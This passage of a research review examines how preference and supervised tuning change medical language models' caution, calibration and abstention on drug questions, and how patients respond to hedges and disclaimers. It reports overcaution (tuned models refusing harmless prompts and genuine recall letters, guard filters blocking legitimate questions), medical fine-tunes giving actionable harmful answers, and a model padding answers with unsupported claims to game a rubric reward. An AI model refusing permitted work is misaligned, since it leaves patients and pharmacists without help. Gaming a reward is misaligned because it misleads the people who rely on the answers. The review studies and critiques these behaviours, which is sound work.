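The models on MOOVE seldom refused or escalated, so the near-zero result for refusal and escalation is weak evidence that clinicians don't care about caution. The paper gives rates between about 1% and 7%, depending on how it groups the answers. If 5% of answers escalated, about one pair in ten would contain one answer that escalated and one that didn't. Even if clinicians had chosen the escalating answer in 70% of those pairs, the pseudo-*R*² would have been only about 0.01.

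The reported 0.0002 is lower still, so clinicians probably had no strong overall preference for or against such answers. They could still have had strong preferences in particular cases. The researchers identified refusals and escalations using text rules that don't distinguish necessary referrals from needless ones. If clinicians reward necessary referrals and punish needless ones, the effects cancel out. These features also don't capture sentences about why a dose might be wrong, which are different from refusals and escalations.

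To find out whether clinicians reward well-placed caution, a researcher would have to show them pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include it. For example, both answers might give the same methotrexate dose, but only one would add that the dose may be too high if the patient has poor kidney function. The researcher would also need pairs in which the extra warning is pointless.

### Comparisons between models

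Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models, but this part of their evidence is weaker. GPT-OSS 120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness (a score of −1 or −2) in 18.0% of ratings, while what they call a "more conservative model" failed in 7.2%. Their table shows that this was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference. So the example shows that two models can be almost equally popular and differ greatly in their failure rates, but not that clinicians preferred dangerous models to careful ones.

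The paper's figure reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate. The sign is hard to interpret. If preference is a score, higher for more popular models, the correlation would mean that popular models fail less often, contrary to the paper's argument. If it is a rank, where 1 is the most popular, the correlation would support the argument. But in the main table, which lists 12 of the models, the correlation is about −0.06 with preference scores and +0.11 with ranks. Both are far from −0.61 and show no visible relationship. With 12 models, a correlation of −0.06 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to +0.5.

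The models also faced different cases, as the researchers acknowledge. Only some models, including GPT-4o, the least preferred, received images of heart tracings (ECGs), and 89.9% of answers about these images failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on what clinicians asked it, and the data can't separate this effect from how safe the model is.

Models failed more often on harder cases without becoming more cautious. Answers to longer vignettes failed on harmlessness in 36.9% of ratings, compared with 22.0% for shorter ones, while the escalation rate hardly changed (1.4% and 1.1%). No model exceeds 18% in the main table, so these failure rates presumably come from a different selection of ratings. The comparison between long and short vignettes is still informative, and it agrees with the evidence that models rarely adjust their caution to the difficulty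 of a question.

Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the ranking by reversing any vote where the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This affects at most about 6% of the 5,168 votes, but it still changed the order of the models, perhaps because several were nearly tied.

### Choosing between two unsafe answers

The better reason not to rely on votes alone is that a vote compares two answers without establishing that either is safe. Suppose two answers to a methotrexate question both wrongly give a daily schedule for arthritis, but one is better organised. A clinician asked only which is better may reasonably pick the organised one. DPO would then make that answer more likely relative to the other, and the vote would do nothing to correct the schedule. MedArena lets clinicians vote for neither answer, which at least identifies such pairs so that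 a developer can leave them out or have a pharmacist write a correct answer.

Votes also don't record how much better the winning answer was. A vote to reject a lethal dose and a vote for bullet points each contribute one pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information (2026)* proposes adding the gap between the two answers' ratings to each pair, and proves that this gives better statistical guarantees if the ratings are accurate. MOOVE already collects safety scores alongside its votes, so a developer could use the gap in harmlessness to give dangerous errors more weight. But because clinicians agree so weakly about safety, one clinician's scores give a poor estimate of the gap, and several clinicians would have to score each pair.

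Developers can also tune a model on several goals at once instead of on a single overall vote. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy (2026)* used this approach, and clinicians preferred the tuned model's answers on every dimension they judged. Ordinary clinician feedback may also be good enough for some purposes. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, reports that a model it aligned using its own clinicians' MOOVE evaluations improved on 11 dimensions, including safety.

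### Overconfidence after preference tuning

Preference tuning can also make a model's probabilities less reliable, even if raters never reward overconfidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to *preference collapse*, in which a tuned model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did. For example, the ideal DPO solution with β at 0.1 turns a 60% preference among raters into a 98% preference in the model.

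Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to questions of fact. The tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is right. A model that gives its chosen option a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right is well calibrated. If tuning raises that probability to 90% without changing which options the model picks, it still gets 60 right but is now overconfident by 30 percentage points.

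Preference collapse is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that tuned models fall far short of the ideal solution. Their measure concerns which answer is likelier, whereas preference collapse is about the size of the difference. Tuning could easily raise the probability a model gives to the answers it already favoured while seldom changing which ones it favours.

Preference tuning doesn't always make models overconfident. Xiao and colleagues chose four open models because they were poorly calibrated, and note that Meta's official version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated. In the test on Indian medical entrance questions, GPT-5's stated confidence was also close to its accuracy as long as the right answer was among the options.

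### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

To repair the damage, Xiao and colleagues train the model again after preference tuning, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, the loss is −log π(*y*), where *y* is the letter of the right answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.6. If it gives the right answer only 1% because it has put nearly all its probability on a wrong one, the loss is 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, and on questions that the model can't reliably answer, its average loss is lowest when it spreads its probability over the options.

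A second version of the method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, so that it learns more about the subject. This raises accuracy but can bring the overconfidence back. The researchers therefore group the answers by confidence, calculate each group's accuracy, and add a penalty for the difference between confidence and accuracy. They repeat this as the model changes.

The penalty can't be the only goal. When the researchers trained a model on it alone, the model ended up guessing at random among four options, which made it almost perfectly calibrated, with 25% confidence and 25% accuracy. They also argue that each model has a level of accuracy beyond which perfect calibration requires giving up some accuracy, but they don't know how to calculate that level.

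The training set had 3,000 questions from three collections, of which only MedMCQA is medical. The test set had 2,000 other questions from the same collections. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for poor calibration, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor.

| Model | After preference tuning | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Second version, with penalty |
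|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

The basic method had the lowest error on every model and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. It did not undo the benefits of preference tuning. GPT-4 chose the repaired models' answers over the unrepaired models' between 46% and 62% of the time.

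Calibration-aware fine-tuning beat temperature scaling less consistently on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from outside the training collections. It was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna. The second version's accuracy gains also shrank, from 17–23 percentage points on the original collections to 2–8 on ARC-Challenge. Much of what the models learned was evidently specific to the kind of question they trained on, so a developer who wants calibrated answers about doses should probably train and test on questions about doses.

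A hospital could use the repaired probabilities to decide which multiple-choice answers to send to a pharmacist. But Xiao and colleagues tested only the probability of a single answer letter and leave free-text answers to future work. The repair also doesn't train the model to express doubt in words, so DeVilling's objection to calibrated models that still sound certain applies too.

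## Whether tuned medical models gave more cautious high-risk answers

To find out whether tuning makes answers about medicines more cautious, researchers would have to test the same model before and after tuning on drug questions that pharmacists had graded by risk. They would count how often the model hedges or abstains when it should, mainly when its answer is wrong or the question leaves out facts, and how often it does so when a direct answer would have been safe.

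Both counts are needed because a model that hedged more often on everything would flag more of its errors, but its hedges would be no better a guide to which answers to check.

No published study appears to have tested whether tuning a model on clinicians' preferences makes its answers to high-risk drug questions more or less cautious. This gap is serious because developers already tune medical models on preferences. The mathematics of DPO shows that tuning could strongly amplify whatever raters reward, but it does not show how a real model's answers about methotrexate would change.

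Researchers could run such a study with existing methods. For their invented drugs, Mo and colleagues had a model judge whether each answer expressed doubt, for example by hedging, suggesting a misspelling or asking for clarification. Depending on the model and the type of invented name, 66% to 98% of the answers that accepted a drug as real expressed no doubt. One of the three models in this analysis, Meditron3-7B, is tuned for medicine, but the results don't show what the tuning changed because they don't include the same model before its medical tuning.

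### Preference tuning on harmful requests

*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Oracle, is the closest study. They tuned four small open models with DPO and with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The prompts came from CARES, which has more than 18,000 synthetic healthcare prompts graded on four levels from harmless to severely harmful. GPT-4o-mini classed each answer as acceptance, caution or refusal, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 200.

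Meditron-8B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, changed the most. After one round of tuning with DPO, its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless prompts it refused or answered cautiously also rose, from 17% to 79%.

The safety score makes this result look better than it is. About three-quarters of the prompts are harmful to some degree, so a model that refused every prompt would score about 0.75. The reported F1 scores imply that Meditron's rate of caution or refusal on harmful prompts rose from roughly 73% to nearly 100%, while the gap between that rate and its rate on harmless prompts shrank from about 56 percentage points to about 20. Tuning seems mainly to have made the model refuse more often, whether or not a prompt was harmful.

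The researchers chose between versions of a model using a combined score, with 60% of the weight on safety and 40% on willingness to answer harmless prompts. Meditron's combined score fell from 0.67 to 0.57 after tuning. The tuned version would score higher only if safety had more than about 72% of the weight. Mistral-7B's combined score did not change, because its safety score rose from 0.56 to 0.60 but its wrongful caution also rose, from 17% to 23%.

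The two Llama models did better. Their safety scores rose from 0.62 to 0.67 and from 0.63 to 0.71, while the relative change in their wrongful caution ranged from a 44% fall to a 25% rise. So preference tuning doesn't always produce over-caution, although it often seems to. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety tuning in general, reports that DPO and related methods frequently cause over-refusal, and proposes an alternative that reduced over-refusal while making models safer.

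The choice of judge also affected how cautious the models were. In the first experiments, each model judged its own answers, without any clinicians' preferences. Llama-8B judged harmless prompts too strictly and grew more over-cautious with further rounds. Using a separate model as the judge partly corrected Meditron's excessive refusals.

Even a better result would be weak evidence about drug questions, because CARES grades how harmful a request is, not how dangerous a wrong answer would be. For example, one moderately harmful prompt in CARES asks how to falsify patient records. An honest patient's question about how often to take methotrexate is harmless, although a wrong answer could be fatal. CARES also counts any caution on a harmless prompt as an error, so it might penalise an answer for warning that the dose depends on kidney function.

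### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with DPO more directly in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, before tuning, after SFT, and after further tuning with DPO. On open-ended questions adapted from medical licensing exams, Llama's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% after SFT and 36% after DPO. Mistral's rose from 22% to 33% and then 40%.

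None of the outcomes measured caution. The researchers scored the models on accuracy, F1 and summary quality. Even after DPO, Llama got 64% of the exam questions wrong, and the study provides no evidence about how confident those wrong answers sounded.

The nearest thing to caution was a task in which the models sorted patients' messages into urgent and non-urgent.

| Model | F1 before tuning | After SFT | After DPO |
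|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

DPO improved Llama's F1 score but made no significant difference to the other model's. F1 penalizes both missed emergencies and false alarms, so the improvement doesn't show whether Llama became more cautious or just more accurate. The study also excluded ambiguous messages, the ones where a cautious model would express doubt.

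For the exam questions, the preferred answer was the correct one and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random. The "preferences" here did not come from clinicians choosing between two plausible answers. DPO can train a model towards whatever distinguishes the two answers in each pair. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), the rejected answers were doctors' original replies, and the preferred answers were the same replies rewritten to be more soothing. A model tuned on such pairs might give kinder answers without being more cautious about doses, and a soothing tone could make a wrong dose more convincing.

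DPO doesn't reliably add knowledge either. *MedLLM* (2026) applied it to a medical model with about 0.1 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. This sharply widened the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers but hardly changed accuracy.

### Brand names, generic names and 300 examples

The strongest evidence that tuning can change how a model handles a misleading drug request comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference tuning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (*When helpfulness backfires*, 2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request is illogical because both names refer to the same drug. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to identify the error.

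The models rarely declined to write the letter. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 wrote it for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B declined most often, but in fewer than half of the cases.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a good reply. They got these replies by telling three GPT models in the prompt that they could reject the request and should first recall how the two names were related. Fine-tuning therefore taught the smaller models to respond in the same way without those hints.

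After tuning, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12% before, and gave the right reason in 79% of its replies. Llama 3 8B rejected 99%, up from 30%, and gave the right reason in 70%. The tuned models also rejected requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so they had learned more than a list of drugs.

The tuned models also refused some valid requests. Chen and colleagues gave them 20, ten of them based on real FDA safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the tuning "did not lead to over-rejection". They argue that the models complied with most requests and gave reasonable explanations when they didn't, usually that the request might be unrealistic.

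That conclusion is too generous. GPT-4o-mini refused 25% of valid requests and Llama refused 40%, and the paper acknowledges that both refused more often than before tuning. With only 20 requests, the true rates could be about 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% to 64% for Llama. The explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it suggests that the models treated an unfamiliar recall as a false one. If a model refuses to write a pharmacist's letter about a genuine recall, patients may keep taking the drug for longer.

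Chen and colleagues also found almost no change on ten standard tests, including medical licensing exams. This shows that the models kept their knowledge, but exam questions rarely resemble the requests a model might wrongly reject. A more likely cause of the refusals is the training data, which contained only requests that deserved rejection. An obvious fix to try is adding valid requests with helpful replies.

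The study also tests whether models correct illogical requests, which is different from whether they express doubt. A firm correction is the right response to such a request, because acetaminophen and Tylenol are known to be the same drug. A model could learn to make that correction every time and still state a wrong methotrexate schedule with complete confidence.

### Prompts instead of tuning

For the larger models, the hints alone worked nearly as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With both hints in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected 94% of the illogical requests and gave the right reason each time. Llama 3 70B rejected 92%. Permission to reject, without the other hint, raised the rejection rate above 60% for GPT-4o and GPT-4 but made little difference for the Llama models.

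Smaller models gained less from the hints. GPT-4o-mini rejected 62% of requests with both hints, compared with 100% after SFT, though the two results came from different drugs. With the hints, Llama 3 8B refused 33 of 50 requests without explaining what was wrong, up from one without them. Chen and colleagues point out that the second hint also has a practical flaw, because whoever writes the prompt must know in advance which fact the model will need.

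Asking for caution in general terms works less well. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical models to act as an emergency physician or nurse, and in some runs as a "cautious" or "bold" physician. The models then decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department.

The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points among 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but often lowered it by about 10 points among 201 routine cases. The roles made models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 points. This probably explains both results, since many of the suspected stroke patients needed to go to hospital and few of the routine patients did.

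The word "cautious" did not have a consistent effect. HuatuoGPT-o1 72B chose emergency care in 72% of cases when prompted as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, but MedGemma 27B chose it in 85% as a cautious physician and 87% as a bold one. A hospital that added "be cautious" to its prompt would have to test the effect on its own model.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer hardly makes them more likely to abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they could answer "I don't know" for 0 points and that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100. On three tests, one of them MedQA, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. *CLEAR* found a similar tendency to answer when its prompt told models to choose "I don't know" if they lacked the certainty to make a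 diagnosis.

In the liver-injury test, by contrast, a prompt got every model to abstain on all 38 drugs that lacked direct evidence. The models there only had to check whether the text they were given contained that evidence, whereas following a stated penalty requires a model to estimate its own chance of being right. Prompts seem to work when caution depends on something the model can check in the text rather than on its assessment of itself.

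### SafeMed-R1 and its clinician-audited data

*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to build expert review into a medical model's training. The team started with Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and 362,130 exam-style questions with worked reasoning. Over two months, 160 physicians scored the items and corrected some, and the team kept 311,088. At least two licensed clinicians approved each item, and each has a record of its scores and edits, so a hospital can look up how clinicians judged it.

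With this many items, reviewers may approve answers out of habit. If the physicians shared the work evenly and worked only on weekdays, two approvals per item would mean about 90 items a day for each physician, or about five minutes per item for someone who did nothing else. About half of the reviewers were in their first or second year of residency. The reviewers scored accuracy, reasoning, completeness, terminology and clinical value, but no category covered whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty.

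After SFT on these items and on examples about safety and ethics, the team trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each of about 10,000 prompts that tried to get unsafe medical help. A reward model scored the answers against criteria from medical ethics, and training made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. GRPO differs from DPO on clinicians' votes, but the scores play a similar role to the votes.

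| | Harm score under stress tests (lower is safer) | MedSafety | MedEthics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.33 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| After SFT | 1.18 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| SafeMed-R1, after GRPO | 1.10 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Ding and colleagues report that unsafe outputs fell by about 3% to 5% in the stress tests. They don't explain how this figure relates to the 17% fall in harm scores. Both improvements are modest, and about two-thirds of the fall in harm scores came from SFT. The team also wrote the MedSafety and MedEthics tests, which cover the same nine safety and eleven ethics topics as the training data, so some of the gain may reflect the models' familiarity with those topics.

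The most relevant result for medicines comes from a comparison of SafeMed-R1 with five junior doctors on 30 written cases. Each contained at least one trap, such as an overdose, a dangerous combination or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. SafeMed-R1 and the doctors did about equally well on correctness. The model's median rating was 5 for medication safety, agreement with guidelines and clinical usefulness, compared with 4 for the doctors.

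This is good evidence that SafeMed-R1 can spot hazards in a prescription. It isn't evidence that tuning made the model more cautious, because the test did not include the untuned Qwen3-32B, which might have done equally well. Every case contained a hazard, so a model that warned about everything would have lost no marks for needless warnings. None of the four ratings measures expressed doubt, so a model that acknowledged a weak point in its answer could get the same marks as one that sounded certain throughout.

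The tuning did not obviously make SafeMed-R1 less useful. Its average score on medical exams rose slightly, from 77.7% to 79.6%. But the team reports no test of how often the model refuses ordinary questions or gives excessive warnings, the kind of problem seen in both Meditron and the brand-name study.

### Medical tuning that weakened refusals

Tuning a model for medicine can also make it less cautious. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MedHarm, a set of 1,100 questions that ask in clinical language for information someone could use to hurt themselves or others. A GPT-5 model graded the answers, counting an answer as unsafe if it contained any dangerous content and as actionable if someone could follow it to do harm. It also scored answers for safe helpfulness, which meant withholding dangerous details while still offering sound guidance.

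| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, medical fine-tune | 4.8% | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | 23.9% | 19.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | 22.6% | 19.1% | 80.0% |

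The first row is Meta's general-purpose model, and the next three are medical models from the same Llama family. UltraMedical gave unsafe answers about 38 times as often as Meta's model, while another medical fine-tune gave them only three times as often. How a model is trained evidently matters more than the subject it is trained on. Li and colleagues suggest that medical supervised fine-tuning adds usable detail without making the model more likely to withhold it when it should.

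According to *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), the developers of the two Aloe models used DPO, a form of preference tuning, first on medical, general and safety preferences, and then on a set of attempts to extract dangerous content. Both models still gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the MedHarm questions. The Qwen version did slightly worse than the general-purpose Qwen model, and the Llama version did much worse than Meta's. These figures show that DPO didn't prevent unsafe answers, but they can't show whether it reduced them, because the developers changed much more than the preferences.

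Li and colleagues also tested guardrails, separate filters that block dangerous questions before they reach the model. Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the harmful questions but also 7.4% of 1,000 legitimate exam questions. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2% of the legitimate questions but missed more than half of the harmful ones. When the researchers put Llama Guard in front of Meta's model, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness dropped from 96.2% to 1.3%. Most people asking the harmful questions would get a bare refusal, including people in distress who needed to know where to find help.

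MedHarm, like CARES, measures resistance to misuse. A model could refuse all 1,100 questions and still tell an arthritis patient to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly. The researchers also did not report how often the models themselves, rather than the filters, refused legitimate questions, so a low rate of unsafe answers might come partly from over-caution.

### Rewards for abstention

Developers can reward abstention directly instead of relying on preferences to encourage it. Mohamadi and colleagues found that prompts had little effect, then trained models with the scoring behind Chow's rule, in which a wrong answer loses *c* points and a model should answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*).

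The medical experiment used five copies of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each trained with a different penalty. All five were trained on 25,600 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA and tested on 4,183 other questions from the same collection. The table covers four of the five copies.

| Penalty *c* | Threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
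| 0 | none | 100% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |

Training made the model respond to the penalty for wrong answers, which prompting had not done. Before training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 point to 5 slightly lowered the model's abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when a higher penalty should have raised it. After training, the copies with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 were each more accurate when answering than their thresholds required. This was also true on MedQA, which has long patient descriptions instead of MedMCQA's short questions.

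The safest versions were nearly useless, though. With a penalty of 5, the model left more than nine in ten questions unanswered and earned about 1.6 points per 100 questions, barely more than if it had never answered. The fifth copy, with a penalty of 10, abstained on 99.6% of questions. Abstaining this often is reasonable for such a weak model, and a stronger one would have more answers worth giving.

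The model tended to abstain on harder questions, but it did not pick them out very precisely. The copy that always answered got 37.6% right on the questions where the copy with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained, compared with 50.1% overall. Compared with always answering, a penalty of 1 lost about 0.65 right answers for each wrong one it prevented, and a penalty of 5 lost about 0.9. Chow found that the trade-off worsened in the same way with printed characters.

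*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used similar scoring on the same question collection, but fixed the penalty at 1 point and varied the reward for abstaining. The prompt included "I don't know" as an option. With a reward of 0.3, wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, right answers fell from 65.4% to 48.0%, and abstentions rose from 7.3% to 41.0%. The model lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. Random abstention would have lost about 2.4 right answers for each wrong one, so the model had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so all these figures are rough.

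A developer can't copy the reward for abstaining from one model to another and expect the same degree of caution. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model, abstained on every question when Jha and colleagues gave it the same reward of 0.3. At −0.25, it abstained on 7% of questions and made nearly as many mistakes as before.

Abstention is harder still to train in free-form answers. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" at first, so the training had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model's abstention rate stayed at zero. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of abstention got the model to abstain but lowered its accuracy. Drug questions from patients are also open-ended, so a developer would probably have to teach the model to express doubt before rewarding it for doing so.

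Both studies also penalised every wrong answer equally, and a model trained this way learns to abstain when a question is hard, regardless of how dangerous a mistake would be. Mohamadi and colleagues used mathematics problems to try to train a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly. Until such training works better, a drug information service might need separate models for high-risk and low-risk questions, and a way to sort the questions first.

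A bare "I don't know" is also of little use to a patient. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which concerns mathematics, gives a model 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, but penalises it for refusing a question it could have solved. If the same scheme were used for medicines, a model would earn most of the reward by naming the missing information, as in "I need your latest kidney test before I can suggest a dose", which is much closer to what a pharmacist would say. Nobody seems to have published a version for drug questions.

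### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also score free-text answers with a rubric during training. Each criterion an answer meets usually earns points, so a model can raise its score by writing more. To counter this, *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of a medical model trained this way, tested taking points off for incorrect content instead of only withholding credit.

The model that could only gain points in training earned a higher reward there, between 0.780 and 0.802, than the model that could also lose them, which earned about 0.75. But it averaged lower on medical tests, at 49.3 against 51.5. It had apparently learned to add more claims that might earn points under the rubric, including unsupported or false ones. The version with penalties and further refinements averaged 51.8 and gave the shortest answers of the models compared.

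This result is encouraging for supporters of direct answers, since the model became more useful while writing less. It isn't direct evidence about caution, because an average across medical tests doesn't separate well-placed warnings from pointless ones. A rubric could separate them if it also deducted points for stock disclaimers and other needless warnings.

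## How patients and professionals respond to doubt and to wrong advice

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. A patient may read that a methotrexate dose depends on kidney function and take the tablets anyway, and a pharmacist may approve a model's answer without checking the drug label. In experiments with patients and professionals, some ways of expressing doubt helped people avoid wrong answers, while others only lowered their trust or discouraged them from verifying the answer.

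### Risk cards and trust

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a line like "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller explanation of the risks works better. They recruited 500 US adults, who all read the same five health conversations with GPT-5.2, on subjects such as diabetes and arthritis. Of these, 116 saw no warning except the usual one-line disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a health conversation in which it occurred and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some people saw cards about AI in general, and others about AI in health. Some also read about the features of language models that cause these risks.

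The cards lowered trust, which averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale with the cards and 3.13 with the disclaimer alone (*d* = −0.45). A randomly chosen person who had seen the cards would report less trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did, and explaining how the models work had no clear extra effect.

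The researchers had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about when to rely on a model, but confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. People who did well on two questions about AI became more confident after seeing the cards, and people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. Both results come from a set of 15 exploratory tests, so one of them could easily be a fluke.

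Lower trust is an improvement only if people had been trusting answers they should have doubted. The experiment can't show whether they had, because nobody asked the participants to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who trusts every answer a little less may check a methotrexate dose with a pharmacist, but may also ignore a correct warning not to take the tablets daily. Confidence is an ambiguous measure too, because a patient who learns that these answers are hard to judge has good reason to feel less confident about judging them.

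The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions (*d* = −0.29). A web search isn't necessarily safer, since searching for a dose can lead to the FDA's label or to a stranger's Reddit post. Participants also had to give the cards far more attention than most patients would, because each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds and they had to rate its importance before moving on.

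### Uncertainty displays and checking

Zhou and colleagues warned people about language models in general. A service could instead show how uncertain the model is about a particular answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 US graduates who had used language models but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Before deciding, they could open the links in its answer or search the web.

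A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw one percentage for the whole answer, and another group saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a percentage for each step. The rest saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty display | Accepted the model's right answers | Accepted the model's wrong answers | Final answers correct |
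|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words, with doubtful ones in red, raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, though a designer would expect it to lower agreement. People accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Accepting more answers would raise accuracy if the model were usually right, but it wouldn't help anyone spot a dangerous dose.

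The diagram of reasoning steps had a more worrying effect, because people checked answers less often when they saw it. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with about 56% without any display, and they also searched the web less often (25% against 34%). They still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to feel they could judge the answer without looking elsewhere. For a question about medicines, that would mean relying on the model's account of its own reasoning instead of clicking through to the label.

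The accuracy of the uncertainty figures limited how well the displays could work. The figures came from GPT-4o-mini itself, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers for which they were accurate, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems provide. A model whose confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones might have produced a better result. The three displays also looked very different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences between their results.

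### Earlier experiments with hedges and disclaimers

Uncertainty expressed in words did help in an earlier experiment. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people relied less on wrong answers and were more accurate. An impersonal hedge, like "there is uncertainty, but...", worked less well. People may notice doubt more in a sentence they are reading than in a chart they have to interpret, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The 2024 paper recommends testing such wording on users before releasing a system, which is sensible because a small change in phrasing altered the effect.

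Disclaimers have a longer history. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people each read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants like Siri and Alexa. In one question, a person with asthma who takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache. The assistant suggested painkillers such as Advil and aspirin, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. Clinicians had judged all four answers potentially harmful.

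Half of the answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%). That is a large effect for a stock sentence and a point against critics of disclaimers, but participants who heard the disclaimer still did not plan to contact anyone in 70% of cases. Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases (42%).

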